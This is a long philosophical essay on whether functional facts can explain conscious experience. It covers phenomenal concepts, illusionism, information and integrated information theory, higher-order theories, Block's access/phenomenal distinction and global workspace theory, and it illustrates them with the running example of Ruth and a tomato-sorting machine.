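Suppose Ruth's supervisor finds out that the woman in the green coat was late because her bus broke down. If that woman was Ruth, he has also found out why Ruth was late, even if he doesn't realise it. "Ruth" and "the woman in the green coat" differ in meaning, but we can argue from one to the other without equivocating if we add the premise that they refer to the same person.

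A type-B materialist can repair the argument from representation in the same way, by adding the premise that phenomenally representing a tomato is the same property as functionally representing it in some suitably rich way. She says that this identity is a posteriori, like that of water with H2O, so nobody could know it by reasoning alone. It gives her the bridge premise, because if the properties are identical, nothing can have one without the other. The repaired argument doesn't equivocate, but it doesn't show that anyone could deduce Ruth's experience from the functions.

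Chalmers thinks that Mary could deduce from the physical facts that water is H2O. In his terms, that identity is empirical but not "epistemically primitive". The identity of experience with a functional state would have to be primitive, because if Mary could deduce it, there would be no lasting epistemic gap, and type-A materialism would be true instead.

Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker deny that Mary could deduce even the facts about water, because we usually have no explicit definition of a word like "water" in microphysical terms on which to base the deduction. Chalmers and Jackson answered that we can often make such deductions without a definition. Hardly anyone can define "game", but someone with a full description of what some children are doing in a playground can work out that they are playing one. This seems right. But even if it isn't, we can't coherently imagine a world that is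 physically just like ours but has no water, whereas many people think they can imagine one without experience. A type-B materialist has to explain this difference without giving up the identity.

### Phenomenal concepts

Many type-B materialists look for the explanation in how we think about our own experiences. Carruthers and Veillet (2007) describe the general idea in *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy*. When you attend to your experience of a tomato and think "this is what red is like", you use a phenomenal concept, a special concept for thinking about experiences you have had. Such concepts are isolated from all your other concepts, so however much you learn about Ruth's brain in scientific terms, it will always make sense to think that all of it might be true and *this* might still be missing. We could therefore imagine zombies, and would feel that science left something out, even if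 materialism were true.

The most influential account of what isolates these concepts is Brian Loar's, which treats them as concepts we use to recognise a kind of experience when we have it again. Papineau, in *Phenomenal and Perceptual Concepts*, starts from how we recognise things we perceive. Suppose Ruth sees an unfamiliar bird. Her visual system stores a template, which she can later use to recognise the bird, imagine it, and gather information about it. Papineau thinks she can also use this template to think about the experience of seeing the bird. When she does so, she has that experience again or recreates it in imagination, so her thought contains a version of the experience it is about.

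This explains why Mary has something to learn. People aren't born with a template for red, so Mary gets one only when she sees something red. Until then, she can think about other people's experiences of red in scientific terms but not in the way they do. When she finally thinks "seeing red is *that* experience", she has a new thought about a fact she already knew. Papineau admits that this explanation depends on an accident of human development, since there could be creatures born with the template. But a Mary born with it would know what it is like to see red before she left her room, so materialists would have no learning to explain.

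Derek Ball and Michael Tye argue that Mary has the ordinary concept of an experience of red all along. *In Defense of Type-A Materialism* (de Sá Pereira 2016) sets out their reasoning. Someone who can't recognise a beech can still have the concept of a beech and disagree sensibly with a botanist about beeches. Similarly, Mary can agree or disagree with people outside about what it is like to see red, which she couldn't do unless she shared their concept.

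But suppose that when Mary comes out, someone shows her a piece of coloured paper without telling her its colour. She can attend to her experience and wonder whether it is the one people have when they see red. As de Sá Pereira says of a similar case, her question makes sense only if she has two concepts that she hasn't yet connected. This is a good reason to think that Mary gains a concept, but not yet that she gains knowledge. De Sá Pereira himself defends type-A materialism and holds that she gains only a new nonconceptual representation of red.

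### How much does introspection tell us?

Schroer, in *Do the primary and secondary intensions of phenomenal concepts coincide in all worlds?*, objects that Loar makes phenomenal concepts too thin. On his reading, when Mary recognises her second experience of red, she learns from her concept only that it is "that property again". But we seem to learn more than this by introspection. We can tell, for instance, that an experience of orange has something in common with experiences of red and yellow. Schroer and Janet Levin have each proposed richer concepts that describe how experiences resemble one another or what elements they contain, but still pick out some of those elements by pointing to them.

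Chalmers thinks introspection tells us much more. If the rivers had turned out to contain some other clear, drinkable liquid, "water" would have referred to that liquid. But "square" would refer to closed figures with four equal sides and four right angles whatever we discovered, because understanding the word requires knowing what a square is. Chalmers holds that phenomenal concepts are like "square". If he is right, we couldn't think about pain using a phenomenal concept while its real nature, some pattern of firing neurons, remained hidden from us.

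Schroer's reply uses Chalmers's own suggestion that experience may be fundamental or may derive from more basic properties that are not themselves experiences. We don't learn which from introspection, so introspection doesn't give us full knowledge of the nature of experience. Papineau accepts that "pain", used as a phenomenal concept, could not have turned out to refer to anything else, but he thinks this is because the concept contains a version of the pain. Imagine a museum card with a piece of rock glued to it and the words "this mineral" written underneath. The card couldn't refer to some other mineral while that piece of rock was on it, but the curator may have no idea what the mineral is made of.

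Papineau also tries to explain the common intuition that experiences can't be brain states. Thinking about pain with a phenomenal concept involves feeling or imagining something like pain, but thinking about neurons doesn't. People therefore easily conclude that scientific descriptions leave out the pain. They leave it out only in the sense that thinking about them doesn't hurt. They can still refer to pain, just as you can think about measles without getting measles. Papineau says that he still has this intuition himself, although he is convinced that it is wrong.

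This plausibly explains why the identity would seem false even if it were true. But a belief that people are naturally inclined to hold can still be true, so the explanation only weakens one of the reasons for rejecting the identity. Chalmers could also ask why thinking about pain should involve anything that feels like pain.

### Would Ruth's zombie twin have phenomenal concepts?

Chalmers published a general argument against the phenomenal concept strategy in 2006. If we can conceive of Ruth's zombie twin as lacking phenomenal concepts, the physical facts don't explain Ruth's phenomenal concepts, and there is a new gap to explain. If we can't, the twin has these concepts too, and Chalmers argued that they then can't explain Ruth's epistemic situation, because she knows that she is conscious and her twin has no such knowledge about itself.

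Carruthers and Veillet point out that, as it stands, this argument equivocates on "phenomenal concept". If a phenomenal concept is the kind Ruth uses to think about *this* experience, we can conceive of her twin lacking it. If it is an isolated concept that someone applies to some of her own perceptual states, the twin must have it, because having such a concept is a matter of function. The claim that there is a new gap relies on the first sense, and the claim that the twin's concepts can't explain Ruth's situation relies on the second. Chalmers had criticised the argument from representation for much the same mistake.

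The mistake is easy to repair, because Chalmers can ask about each kind of concept separately. Carruthers and Veillet then defend the strategy for concepts that we describe by their functions. They compare Ruth and her twin to two people on different planets who both say that water is refreshing. On one planet "water" refers to H2O, and on the other to a different liquid that looks and tastes the same. Both people are right, although they are talking about different things. Likewise, when the twin says "I am conscious", she may be saying something true about whatever state plays the role in her that experience plays in Ruth. If she had grown up in a black-and-white room, then on leaving it she would learn as much as Mary did, but about a different state.

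Chalmers thinks it is obvious that the twin knows less than Ruth. Carruthers and Veillet answer that the twin's situation is dreadful because her states don't feel like anything, but that this doesn't make her beliefs false. They say Chalmers is asking too much if he counts having the experience as part of what Ruth's concepts must explain, because the strategy is meant to explain why there seems to be a gap, not experience itself.

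Papineau gives a simpler answer. He thinks that anything physically identical to Ruth would have her experiences, so the twin we imagine is impossible. He also considers a harder case, a silicon creature that shares all of Ruth's functions. If consciousness requires a carbon-based brain, this creature has phenomenal concepts in the functional sense but no experience. Papineau accepts that its concepts would still connect it to its silicon states just as ours connect us to our experiences. But he is inclined to think that a creature with all of Ruth's functions couldn't lack experience, because experiences are probably functional states.

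These replies defend materialism well. If materialism is true and we have concepts of this kind, we should expect to be able to imagine zombies, so our ability to imagine them is weaker evidence against materialism than it seemed. But the strategy gives no positive reason to believe the identity. As Carruthers and Veillet acknowledge, it also assumes that we can explain what concepts represent without mentioning consciousness. Someone who thinks all representation comes from experience won't accept this.

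### Do identities need explaining?

Chalmers says that even if type-B materialism is true, it gives up on explaining consciousness the way biologists explained heredity, from physical facts alone. A type-B materialist also needs a principle linking certain functional states to experience, and nobody can deduce that principle from the physical facts. A dualist's theory would have the same structure. Chalmers says that calling the principle an identity preserves the letter of materialism but loses much of its spirit.

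Papineau replies that identities don't need explaining. Someone who learns that Cicero and Tully were the same man may ask how historians know, but it would be odd to ask why Cicero was Tully. On this view, we ask why two things go together only if we think they are distinct, so people who ask why a brain state gives rise to an experience have already assumed that the state and the experience are different things.

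Both of them have a point. If the identity is true, being unable to explain why it holds is no objection to it, but we still need a reason to believe it. The supervisor doesn't need to know why Ruth is the woman in the green coat, but he does need some evidence that she is, such as a report from a colleague who saw her put it on. Mary's deduction would settle the question for water, but no such deduction is available for experience, so the type-B materialist has to appeal to the simplicity of her view, as Tye did.

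### Grounding without reduction

A materialist can also give up the identity, since materialism requires only that the physical facts necessitate the facts about experience. As we saw, Pautz suggests that phenomenal representation is irreducible but fully grounded in brain states. One fact grounds another when the second holds in virtue of the first. If Ruth makes an unkind remark, for example, it is unkind in virtue of what she said, to whom and why, even if we can't define "unkind" in neutral terms. Pautz compares his view to the idea that facts about what people ought to do depend entirely on other facts but don't reduce to them.

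He proposes grounding laws of roughly this form: if someone is in brain state B, then in virtue of this she phenomenally represents the property f(B), where f is a rule that maps brain states to perceptible properties. If the rule is systematic enough, we won't need a separate law for each brain state, just as we don't need a separate rule to convert each temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit. We could use such a law to predict which smell goes with a new pattern of brain activity, so it would give us an explanation of a kind.

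Pautz admits that these laws complicate his view. It still differs from dualism because it doesn't allow the same brain states to exist without the experiences. The proposal doesn't answer Chalmers's complaint about primitive principles, because nobody could deduce the grounding laws from physics. It also gives little support to the original argument from representation. Pautz's laws start from brain states, regardless of what those states track, and he thinks that a lone brain in empty space could phenomenally represent roundness. If he is right, explaining what Ruth's states functionally represent may not help explain her experience at all.

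### Illusionism

Pautz also suspects that nothing has the redness we see. On his view, Ruth's experience is real and represents the redness as being in front of her, but the redness isn't on the surface of the tomato or in her brain. Illusionists say something similar about the experience itself.

Frankish's *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (2016) starts with a man who seems to move objects with his mind. We could revise physics to allow for psychic forces, look for a known force that lets him do it, or conclude that he isn't really doing it and try to find the trick. Frankish thinks we have the same options with phenomenal character. Dualists revise their view of nature, most materialists look for a physical explanation, and Frankish recommends concluding that phenomenal character isn't real and looking for what makes it seem real.

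When Ruth sees a tomato, her visual state has many complicated physical properties. If she introspects, she represents this state as having a single, simple quality, the felt redness of her experience, and not in all its detail. Frankish calls the physical property that causes this mistake quasi-phenomenal redness. Beghetto (2024), in *The Realist Dilemma*, calls such properties the "causal prompt" of the illusion. There is nothing it is like to have them, and explaining them is an ordinary scientific task.

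Nicholas Humphrey suggests that some of our brain states, when we introspect them, are like an ungainly object Richard Gregory built, which looks like an impossible solid triangle from exactly one angle. Dennett compares the contents of our minds to the icons on a computer screen. You can delete a file by dragging a picture to a bin, although the machine contains no picture or bin. Frankish adds that learning about the illusion doesn't make it go away, just as two lines can still look unequal after you have measured them and found that they are the same length.

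Illusionism doesn't supply the missing bridge premise. If Frankish is right, Ruth functionally represents the tomato but doesn't phenomenally represent it, so the first kind of representation doesn't suffice for the second. On his view it doesn't have to, because there is no phenomenal representation to explain. Illusionists must still explain why people think they have experiences with phenomenal character, which is called the "illusion problem". It is easier than the hard problem only if the mistake itself consists in functional representation. Frankish insists that it does, since explaining the illusion by giving introspection its own phenomenal character would defeat the purpose.

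Chalmers counts this as a form of type-A materialism, and says it differs only in terminology from the view that "consciousness" just means certain functions. Frankish uses "experience" for the direct output of our senses, so he can say that Ruth has experiences. In *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*, Frankish (2024) also rejects the charge that illusionists deny consciousness itself, and says they deny the properties that people have traditionally thought make experience conscious. He still denies that anyone is conscious in the sense Chalmers and Nagel had in mind.

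### Two senses of "seems"

Many people think this position refutes itself. If it seems to Ruth that she is having an experience, they say, then she is having one, because its seeming that way to her is already an experience. We can set out the objection like this:

1. The illusionist admits that it seems to Ruth that she is having an experience with a phenomenal character.
2. If it seems that way to her, she is having such an experience.
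3. So she is having such an experience.

"Seems" has the same two senses as "represents". In the functional sense, something seems true to you if you are in a state that inclines you to judge that it is true. For example, you can say that it seems the bus isn't coming without meaning that you are having any particular experience. In the phenomenal sense, something seems true to you only if you have a conscious experience as of its being true.

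If "seems" has its functional sense, the illusionist accepts the first premise but has no reason to accept the second. The second premise is true if "seems" has its phenomenal sense, but the argument then works only if we assume that things seem to Ruth in that sense, which the illusionist denies.

Frankish uses "illusion" to mean only that we represent our own states wrongly and are strongly inclined to make judgements based on the error. The word is easy to misread because, when a straight stick looks bent in water, most people would say that the illusion consists in having a visual experience as of a bent stick. An illusion of experience then sounds like an experience of having an experience.

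Beghetto discusses a more careful version of the objection. Many philosophers accept what she calls No-Gap, the thesis that we can't distinguish the appearance of a phenomenal property from its reality. On this view, if you appear to be in pain, you are in pain. These philosophers regard No-Gap as irrefutable and conclude that illusionism is incoherent, but Beghetto explains that illusionists can reject the thesis.

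Anyone who finds zombies conceivable should also be careful with No-Gap. Ruth's zombie twin is just as inclined as Ruth to judge that she is having an experience of red. In the functional sense, it seems to the twin that she is having one, but by definition she isn't. So someone who uses zombies to argue against materialism cannot also hold that seeming to have an experience, in the functional sense, guarantees having one. The guarantee holds only in the phenomenal sense, where it is trivial.

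She could still say she simply knows that things seem to her in the phenomenal sense. That may be true, but it is a claim about her evidence and does not prove that illusionism is incoherent.

### Explaining why we believe in consciousness

*The paradox of phenomenal judgement and the case against illusionism* also distinguishes two readings of "seems". It argues that illusionism is incoherent if the seeming is an experience, and that otherwise it threatens only our justification for believing in experience. This seems correct, but losing that justification would still be serious.

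Suppose villagers believe a ghost moans in the old mill. An engineer finds that the noise comes from the wind in a loose shutter, and that they would have heard it whether or not there was a ghost. She has taken away their reason for believing in the ghost, though she hasn't proved there isn't one. Dennett and others hope to do the same for consciousness by explaining our beliefs and reports about it, a task philosophers call the meta-problem of consciousness. If we can solve it by describing what the brain does, perhaps we won't need to suppose there is anything more.

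Chalmers has two replies. The first is that the strategy works only if beliefs are functional states, which he doubts. If Ruth's belief that she is having a certain experience partly consists of that experience, then a functional explanation of the belief is incomplete. The materialist can still explain why she is disposed to say she is having the experience, but would need to show that there is nothing else to explain.

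His second reply distinguishes two kinds of warrant, or justification. If we can explain everything Ruth says about her experience by describing her brain, the rest of us may lose the reason her reports gave us to believe in that experience. But Ruth also has first-person warrant from her own experience, whereas the villagers never had that kind of access to the ghost.

The illusionist will point out that Ruth's zombie twin also says she has her own experience to go on, with the same conviction and because of the same brain events. If the twin can be that sure and still be wrong, it is hard to see why Ruth's conviction should count for much.

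Chalmers can answer that Ruth's experience is evidence her twin lacks. This answer has some plausibility, since you may know that you are awake even though dreamers are sometimes just as sure that they are. But only someone who already believes in phenomenal experience will agree that Ruth has this extra evidence, so the answer can't settle her dispute with the illusionist.

The strategy threatens a dualist more than a type-B materialist. If physical processes are enough to produce Ruth's words, and experience is something over and above those processes, she would have said the same things without experience. Her words are then no better evidence of experience than the moaning was of a ghost. This is roughly the paradox of phenomenal judgement. Papineau doesn't face it, because he thinks the experience is one of the physical causes of what she says.

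Tartaglia, in *What is at Stake in Illusionism?*, worries that the materialist version of illusionism leaves our inclinations to make judgements about consciousness without any rational basis and threatens the evidence from which we built our physical picture of the world. An illusionist could reply to the second point that a scientist needs only to be in states that reliably carry information about her instruments, and that such states need no phenomenal character. This reply succeeds if evidence is a matter of function, but the illusionist would have to defend that assumption too.

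### False beliefs about something real, or beliefs about nothing?

Tartaglia agrees with Frankish that there is no stable position between illusionism and rejecting materialism. Frankish reaches this view by asking what materialists like Tye and Papineau mean by a phenomenal property. Many materialists say that phenomenal properties are real but that we are wrong to think of them as private or indescribable. Frankish asks how such properties differ from his quasi-phenomenal ones, which are also physical and also cause our mistakes. He doubts that anyone can describe a property that is more than quasi-phenomenal but still physical.

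A type-B materialist can use Loar's thin concepts to answer Frankish. If Ruth's concept picks out a property only as "that property again", it doesn't describe the property as simple or private, so a physical property can fit it. A richer concept could misdescribe a physical property in more ways. The thinness that Schroer complains about therefore also protects Loar from Frankish's objection. In *Defining consciousness and denying its existence. Sailing between Charybdis and Scylla*, Kammerer (2025) discusses the difficult question of how to define consciousness before denying that it exists.

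The disagreement depends partly on what fixes the content of our representations. Illusionists say that when Ruth introspects, she represents her visual state as having a property that nothing has ever had. Tracking theories make this hard to understand, because they imply that if her introspective state reliably occurs together with a certain brain property, it represents that property correctly, and there is no illusion. Mendelovici raised a similar difficulty about colours. Millikan's theory has the same problem, since phenomenal redness can't have helped anyone's ancestors if it never existed.

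The illusionist could instead appeal to functional role. Perhaps Ruth represents her state as phenomenally red because introspecting it leads her to say that science couldn't capture it, that Mary would learn something by having it, and that a zombie would lack it. But if these inclinations are mistaken and don't help determine what her representation is about, then Ruth is thinking about a real brain property and has some false beliefs about it.

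Papineau believes that when we think about the felt redness of an experience, we are thinking about something real but are wrong about it, like people who thought that the stars were holes in the sky. Frankish believes that we aren't thinking about anything real, like the astronomers who believed in Vulcan, a planet that doesn't exist. They could agree about everything that happens in Ruth's brain and still disagree about this, just as Shea and Neander could about the frog.

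## The same ambiguity in "information", "perception" and "awareness"

Chalmers thought that "perception" and "information" invite the same equivocation as "representation". We can add "awareness", and "consciousness" itself.

An ambiguous word causes errors only when someone's reasoning depends on mixing up its senses. Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, gives the example of seventeenth-century experimenters in Florence who used one term, roughly "degree of heat", for both temperature and heat. When they judged two sources by whether they could melt paraffin, source A seemed hotter than source B. When they judged them by how much ice each could melt in a given time, B seemed hotter than A. Using separate words for temperature and heat removes the paradox, because a candle flame has a much higher temperature than a bath of warm water, but the bath can melt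 more ice.

Physicists identified the temperature of a gas with the average kinetic energy of its molecules. They knew that they had two concepts, and they proposed, based on evidence, that both referred to the same property. We can call this an open identification. To tell it apart from an equivocation, we can replace the ambiguous word with a separate phrase for each sense. An argument that equivocates will then stop looking convincing, while an open identification will look the same, and we can ask what evidence supports it.

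### Information

The sorting machine's signal is too unreliable to carry the information that a tomato is red in Dretske's strict sense. Engineers use a measure due to Claude Shannon, which comes in degrees. It tells us how much a signal reduces our uncertainty. If a tomato must be red or green, and the probability that it is red is p, then our uncertainty about its colour, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

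Our uncertainty about a tomato's colour is 0 bits when we are sure of the colour and 1 bit when both colours are equally likely. Half the tomatoes that reach the machine are red, so we start with 1 bit of uncertainty. The circuit fires for 98% of the red tomatoes and 3% of the green ones, or 50.5% of all the tomatoes.

- When the circuit fires, the probability that the tomato is red is about 0.970, which leaves 0.193 bits of uncertainty.
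- When it doesn't fire, the probability is about 0.020, which leaves 0.143 bits.
- On average, 0.505 × 0.193 + 0.495 × 0.143 ≈ 0.17 bits remain.

The signal therefore carries 1 − 0.17 = 0.83 bits about colour.

Nothing about experience follows from this number. Ruth's choices would also carry 0.83 bits if she put 98% of the red tomatoes and 3% of the green ones in the ripe crate, and so would her zombie twin's. The signal of a badly wired machine that fired for 2% of the red tomatoes and 97% of the green ones would carry the same amount. The original machine's signal carries only 0.35 bits when one tomato in ten is red.

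People also use "information" for what someone learns by having an experience. When Mary sees her first tomato, we naturally say that she gets new information about what red looks like. An argument can equivocate between this sense and the sense in which information is measured in bits. Suppose its first premise is that we can explain in functional terms how Ruth's brain gets all its information about the tomato, and its second is that once we have explained all the information she gets by looking, we have explained her experience. The first premise is plausible if we are counting bits, but the second is plausible only if the information includes what red looks like to her. The argument has no force if "information" has the same sense in both premises.

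Chalmers gives the best defence of a link between information and experience. He noticed that colour experiences vary in three ways, in hue, saturation and intensity, and that the visual system also analyses light along three axes. The same abstract pattern of similarities and differences therefore occurs in both the brain's processing and experience. He suggested that information, or at least some of it, has both a physical and a phenomenal aspect, and that this is a basic law of nature.

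Chalmers called the suggestion extremely speculative, but he didn't equivocate, because he named both aspects and said that a law connects them. A materialist can't use the suggestion, since experience is fundamental under this law. It may also attribute experience too widely. Unless only some kinds of information have a phenomenal aspect, even a thermostat has a very simple experience, and presumably the sorting machine does too. Chalmers left open whether the phenomenal aspect is limited in this way, and thought the idea of a thermostat having experience less implausible than it sounds.

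The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory starts instead from features that he thinks every experience has, such as unity. When Ruth sees a red, round tomato, she has a single experience of it, rather than separate experiences of redness and roundness. Tononi then asks what a physical system must be like to account for such features. Roughly, he answers that its present state must constrain its own past and future states in a way that its parts could not if we cut the connections between them. The quantity Φ (phi) measures how far this is true of a system. In later versions of the theory, an experience is identical with the structure of these causal relations.

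Integrated information depends on how a system affects itself, so the sorting machine's 0.83 bits of information about tomatoes don't count towards it. The machine's Φ is zero because its signals run only one way, from the sensor to the circuit to the flap. On Tononi's theory, it therefore has no experience.

The charge of equivocation doesn't apply to Tononi, because he doesn't start from a functional notion of information that everyone accepts and then move to experience. But a careless follower could still equivocate on "integrated". Calling Ruth's experience "integrated" describes how the tomato appears to her, while calling her brain "integrated" means that its causal powers would change if we cut it in two. The first might well depend on the second, but the shared word is no evidence that it does. Tononi's supporters propose the link as the best explanation of what experience is like,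 so the identification is still open to question.

Even with this identification, the argument from functions to consciousness fails. Ruth's zombie twin is her physical duplicate, so it has the same Φ, and anyone who finds the twin conceivable can conceive of integrated information without experience. The theory also implies that what a system does is not enough for experience. We could build two machines that sort every tomato alike, one with internal feedback loops and one without, and according to the theory only the first could be conscious. Because the machines would behave identically, no behavioural test could show whether the theory was right about them.

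### Perception

An automatic door perceives people in the sense that it detects them and opens. When we say that Ruth perceives a tomato, we usually mean that she also experiences it. Chalmers means detection and its uses when he lists perception with learning, memory and language among the things we explain by finding a mechanism that performs a certain function.

The same ambiguity affects "recognise". People with prosopagnosia can't recognise even their closest relatives by sight. Block describes an experiment by Sergent and Poncet in which some of these patients looked at faces they said were unfamiliar, yet were very good at choosing the right name from two people with the same occupation, such as Reagan and Bush. They recognised these faces if recognising a face means responding to it in a way that depends on whose face it is, but not if the face must also look familiar.

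Suppose someone argues that neuroscientists can explain how Ruth perceives a tomato, that perceiving a tomato means being conscious of it, and that neuroscientists can therefore explain one kind of consciousness. If "perceives" means "detects", the second premise is false, because the automatic door detects people without being conscious of them. If it means "experiences", the first premise assumes what the argument was supposed to establish.

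A defender could say that perceiving is a single kind of process with both conscious and unconscious instances, as many psychologists assume. The word is then unambiguous, but a general theory of perception won't explain what makes some of it conscious. Or the defender could share Phillips's doubts about unconscious perception and say that all genuine perception is conscious. Then showing that a system detects tomatoes is no longer enough to show that it perceives them. Either way, the argument needs another premise about what else a detecting state must do to be an experience. Tye tries to supply that premise by openly identifying experiences with states that meet further conditions. An argument that relies only on the word "perceives" equivocates between detecting something and experiencing it.

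### Awareness and higher-order thoughts

Francis Crick's collaborator Christof Koch once told an interviewer that he wanted to set aside subjective feelings and study visual awareness. In his sense, you are aware of a cup if you can say that there is a cup with liquid in it and take it when he hands it to you. Chalmers, who quotes the interview, also suggests reserving "awareness" for a functional notion, the direct availability of information for controlling behaviour. But in everyday speech, being aware of a toothache usually means feeling it. It would be a mistake to explain awareness in Koch's sense and then claim to have explained the feeling of a toothache, and Koch did not make this claim.

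Higher-order theories of consciousness rely on the notion of awareness in a subtler way. David Rosenthal's version rests on an argument of roughly this form:

1. A mental state is conscious just when the person in that state is suitably aware of being in it.
2. We can be aware of something either by sensing it or by having a thought about it.
3. We don't sense our own mental states. If we did, the sensing would have qualities of its own, and we never find any.
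4. So a mental state is conscious just when the person has a suitable thought that she is in it.

We would call someone's anger unconscious if she had no idea that she was angry, which supports the first premise. The word "suitable" excludes thoughts that depend on observation or inference. If Ruth notices that she is slamming the crates down and works out that she must be angry, that alone doesn't make her anger conscious. The thought also needn't be conscious itself. If it had to be, she would need another thought about that one, and so on without end.

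If the thought is a functional matter, this argument seems to lead from functions to experience, but "aware" can mean two things in it. If being aware of a pain means experiencing it, the first premise is hard to deny, but the second is false, because Ruth can have thoughts about her dentist's drill without experiencing anything of the kind. If it only means representing the pain, the second premise is acceptable, but the first becomes a substantial claim about experience. The example of anger doesn't support that claim very well. It shows that we call a state unconscious when its owner doesn't know about it, but there may have been something it was like for her to be angry all along.

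In an example of Block's, you are deep in conversation when, at noon, you realise that someone has been drilling in the street outside and that you have been hearing it for some time. The thought about your hearing comes only at noon, so if you were already experiencing the noise, experience doesn't need a higher-order thought. Rosenthal could reply that you had an unnoticed thought earlier, or that at noon you formed a false impression of what your morning had been like. Neither reply is absurd, but we couldn't learn from the meaning of "aware" that either is true.

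In the best-known objection to such theories, Alvin Goldman points out that a rock doesn't become conscious when somebody thinks about it, and asks why a pain should.

Lycan, who also explains consciousness by the mind's representation of its own states, thinks this is mainly a matter of how we use words. On his view, calling a mental state conscious just means that its owner is aware of it, and we don't call a rock conscious when someone is aware of it. Similarly, a man becomes "wanted" when the police start looking for him, though nothing in him has to change, and we wouldn't call an umbrella "wanted" because they were looking for it. This is a good answer if "conscious" means only that the owner is aware of the state, but it doesn't explain why a pain someone is aware of should feel like anything.

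Rosenthal replies that the thought doesn't give the pain any new quality, but makes the person appear to herself to be in pain. A thought about a rock can't have that effect, because it isn't about a state of the thinker. He accepts that if someone had the thought without any pain, it would be for her just as if she were in pain. On this view, we don't need to explain why thinking about pains transforms them while thinking about rocks doesn't, because it transforms neither. But "appears" has the same two senses as "seems" in the dispute about illusionism. In the functional sense, Ruth's twin also appears to itself to be in pain. Rosenthal needs the phenomenal sense, so he has to show that having the right thought is enough to appear to oneself to be in pain in that sense.

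Kriegel has developed another reply, on which the pain and the awareness of it belong to one complex state that represents itself. A rock outside my head can't be part of such a state, which explains why rocks are different. But this doesn't explain why a state that represents itself should be an experience.

The rock objection therefore doesn't refute higher-order theories, but to answer it, their defenders must say what they mean by "conscious". Block also objects that babies and dogs may be unable to think about themselves in complicated ways, and that we should need a lot of persuading to conclude that they feel nothing. Georges Rey pointed out that ordinary laptops scan their own internal states. Rosenthal can answer that the thoughts he requires are fairly simple and that a laptop's scanning isn't thought.

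He also has some evidence. People who learn new words for describing wine often find that wine tastes different to them, which suggests that what we can think about our sensations affects what they are like. This evidence doesn't show that a sensation is like something only because we have a thought about it. The theory is best understood as a proposed identification that has some evidence in its favour but remains unproven. Anyone who presents it as following from the truism that we are aware of our conscious states is equivocating.

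### Access and phenomenal consciousness

Block thinks "consciousness" itself is ambiguous between phenomenal and access consciousness. Phenomenal consciousness is experience. He says he can't define it without circularity and can only point to examples. A state is access-conscious if its content is ready for use in reasoning and in the rational control of action and speech. He doesn't require speech, because he wants to allow that chimpanzees have such states. He includes the word "rational" to exclude the guesses that people with blindsight make.

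On Block's account, whether a state is access-conscious depends on what the rest of the mind can do with it at the time. A thought you can access now may be inaccessible later. But a state that stops feeling like pain is no longer a pain in the phenomenal sense.

The imaginary superblindsighter would have access without experience. For experience without access, Block uses a simpler version of the drill story, in which you realise at noon only that there is a noise outside and that it has been going on for some time. He thinks you experienced the noise all morning but had access to it only from noon. This is less clear than he suggests, because his definition of access requires only that the content be ready for use, and you could presumably have used it at any moment by paying attention. To get a clear case, he would have to say that this kind of readiness isn't enough for access.

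Block introduced the distinction to expose a fallacy. Several writers had argued roughly as follows:

1. People with blindsight are not conscious of what is in the blind part of their visual field.
2. They don't use information about it in reasoning or in deliberate action.
3. So a function of consciousness is to make information available for reasoning and deliberate action.

Searle made a similar argument from people who have a certain kind of epileptic seizure while driving or playing the piano. They carry on, but mechanically and reportedly with no consciousness at all. Searle concluded that consciousness helps make behaviour flexible and creative.

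If "consciousness" means access consciousness, the conclusion about blindsight is trivial, since access consciousness just is availability for such uses. If it means phenomenal consciousness, the conclusion is interesting but doesn't follow, because on the usual view of blindsight the patients lack both kinds, and a fault in the machinery of access could explain what they fail to do. Block doesn't say the conclusion is false. The lack of experience may cause the lack of access, but that hypothesis needs its own evidence.

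Block's charge is the one most similar to Chalmers's. In both cases, someone takes an obvious truth about a functional notion and transfers it to experience because one word covers both. But Block's opponents reach a conclusion about what experience does, while Chalmers's reach one about what would explain it. Someone could avoid the first mistake by not assuming that experience has the function of guiding action, but still make the second by thinking that a theory of how information guides action has explained experience.

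A definition can contain the same mistake. Larry Jacoby and his colleagues inferred subjective experience from people's ability to control what they do, and counted any influence people can't control as unconscious. Block points out that this definition rules out any experience that makes no difference to later behaviour. He compares it to a sociologist's definition of a scientific paper's quality as the number of times other papers cite it.

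Block claimed to find some confusion of this kind in nearly every article he read on the subject. Atkinson and Davies (1995), in *Consciousness without conflation*, replied that there is less of it in cognitive psychology than he suspects. They agree that theories of information processing can't fully explain phenomenal consciousness, but they think some of the reasoning Block criticises makes sense given the everyday view of how experience and access are related. For instance, most of us assume that we can report a glass and reach for it because we consciously see it. A psychologist who takes this for granted may have left out a premise without confusing two senses of a word. This seems fair to many of the people Block criticises, but the missing premise is about experience, and experiments on access alone don't support it.

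Distinguishing the concepts of phenomenal and access consciousness doesn't show that they pick out two things. *How Not To Find the Neural Correlate of Consciousness* (Block 1996) compares them to the concepts of water and H2O, and Block allows that the two kinds of consciousness may be the same thing in the brain. He had said earlier that anyone uneasy about phenomenal consciousness should look closely at access consciousness, because it is a good candidate for a reductive identification.

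In *Access and Qualia*, Clark makes the stronger claim that in at least one kind of case, given the facts about access, we can't conceive of phenomenal consciousness being absent. If he is right, we could deduce experience from access in those cases, and type-A materialists would have at least part of the a priori link they need. Someone who finds zombies conceivable will deny that there are any such cases, since a zombie has all the access we have.

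### The global workspace

Block uses Baars's global workspace theory as an example of confusing experience with access. Baars says his theory is about the nature of experience, including your private experience of a word on the page, your image of yesterday's breakfast and the feeling of a toothache. But the workspace model describes access. Chalmers complains that papers on consciousness often begin with the mystery of experience and end with a theory of something like report, so that the reader feels like the victim of a bait-and-switch.

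The disputed argument has two steps. First, broadcasting explains why Ruth is conscious of the tomato, because it explains why she can report it, remember it and reason about it. Second, if we have explained why she is conscious of the tomato, we have explained her experience. The second step needs the bridge premise if "conscious of" has the access sense throughout, and the first step needs it if the phrase has the phenomenal sense throughout.

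Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, give the workspace theorists' answer. They are aware of the distinction and say that they are describing consciousness in the functional sense of access, but they deny that this leaves anything out. In their view, to be conscious of information is for it to enter the workspace, "nothing more, nothing less". They expect the hard problem to dissipate once we understand in enough detail how the brain processes conscious information, and they suspect that people who still feel that something is missing are dualists or vitalists without knowing it.

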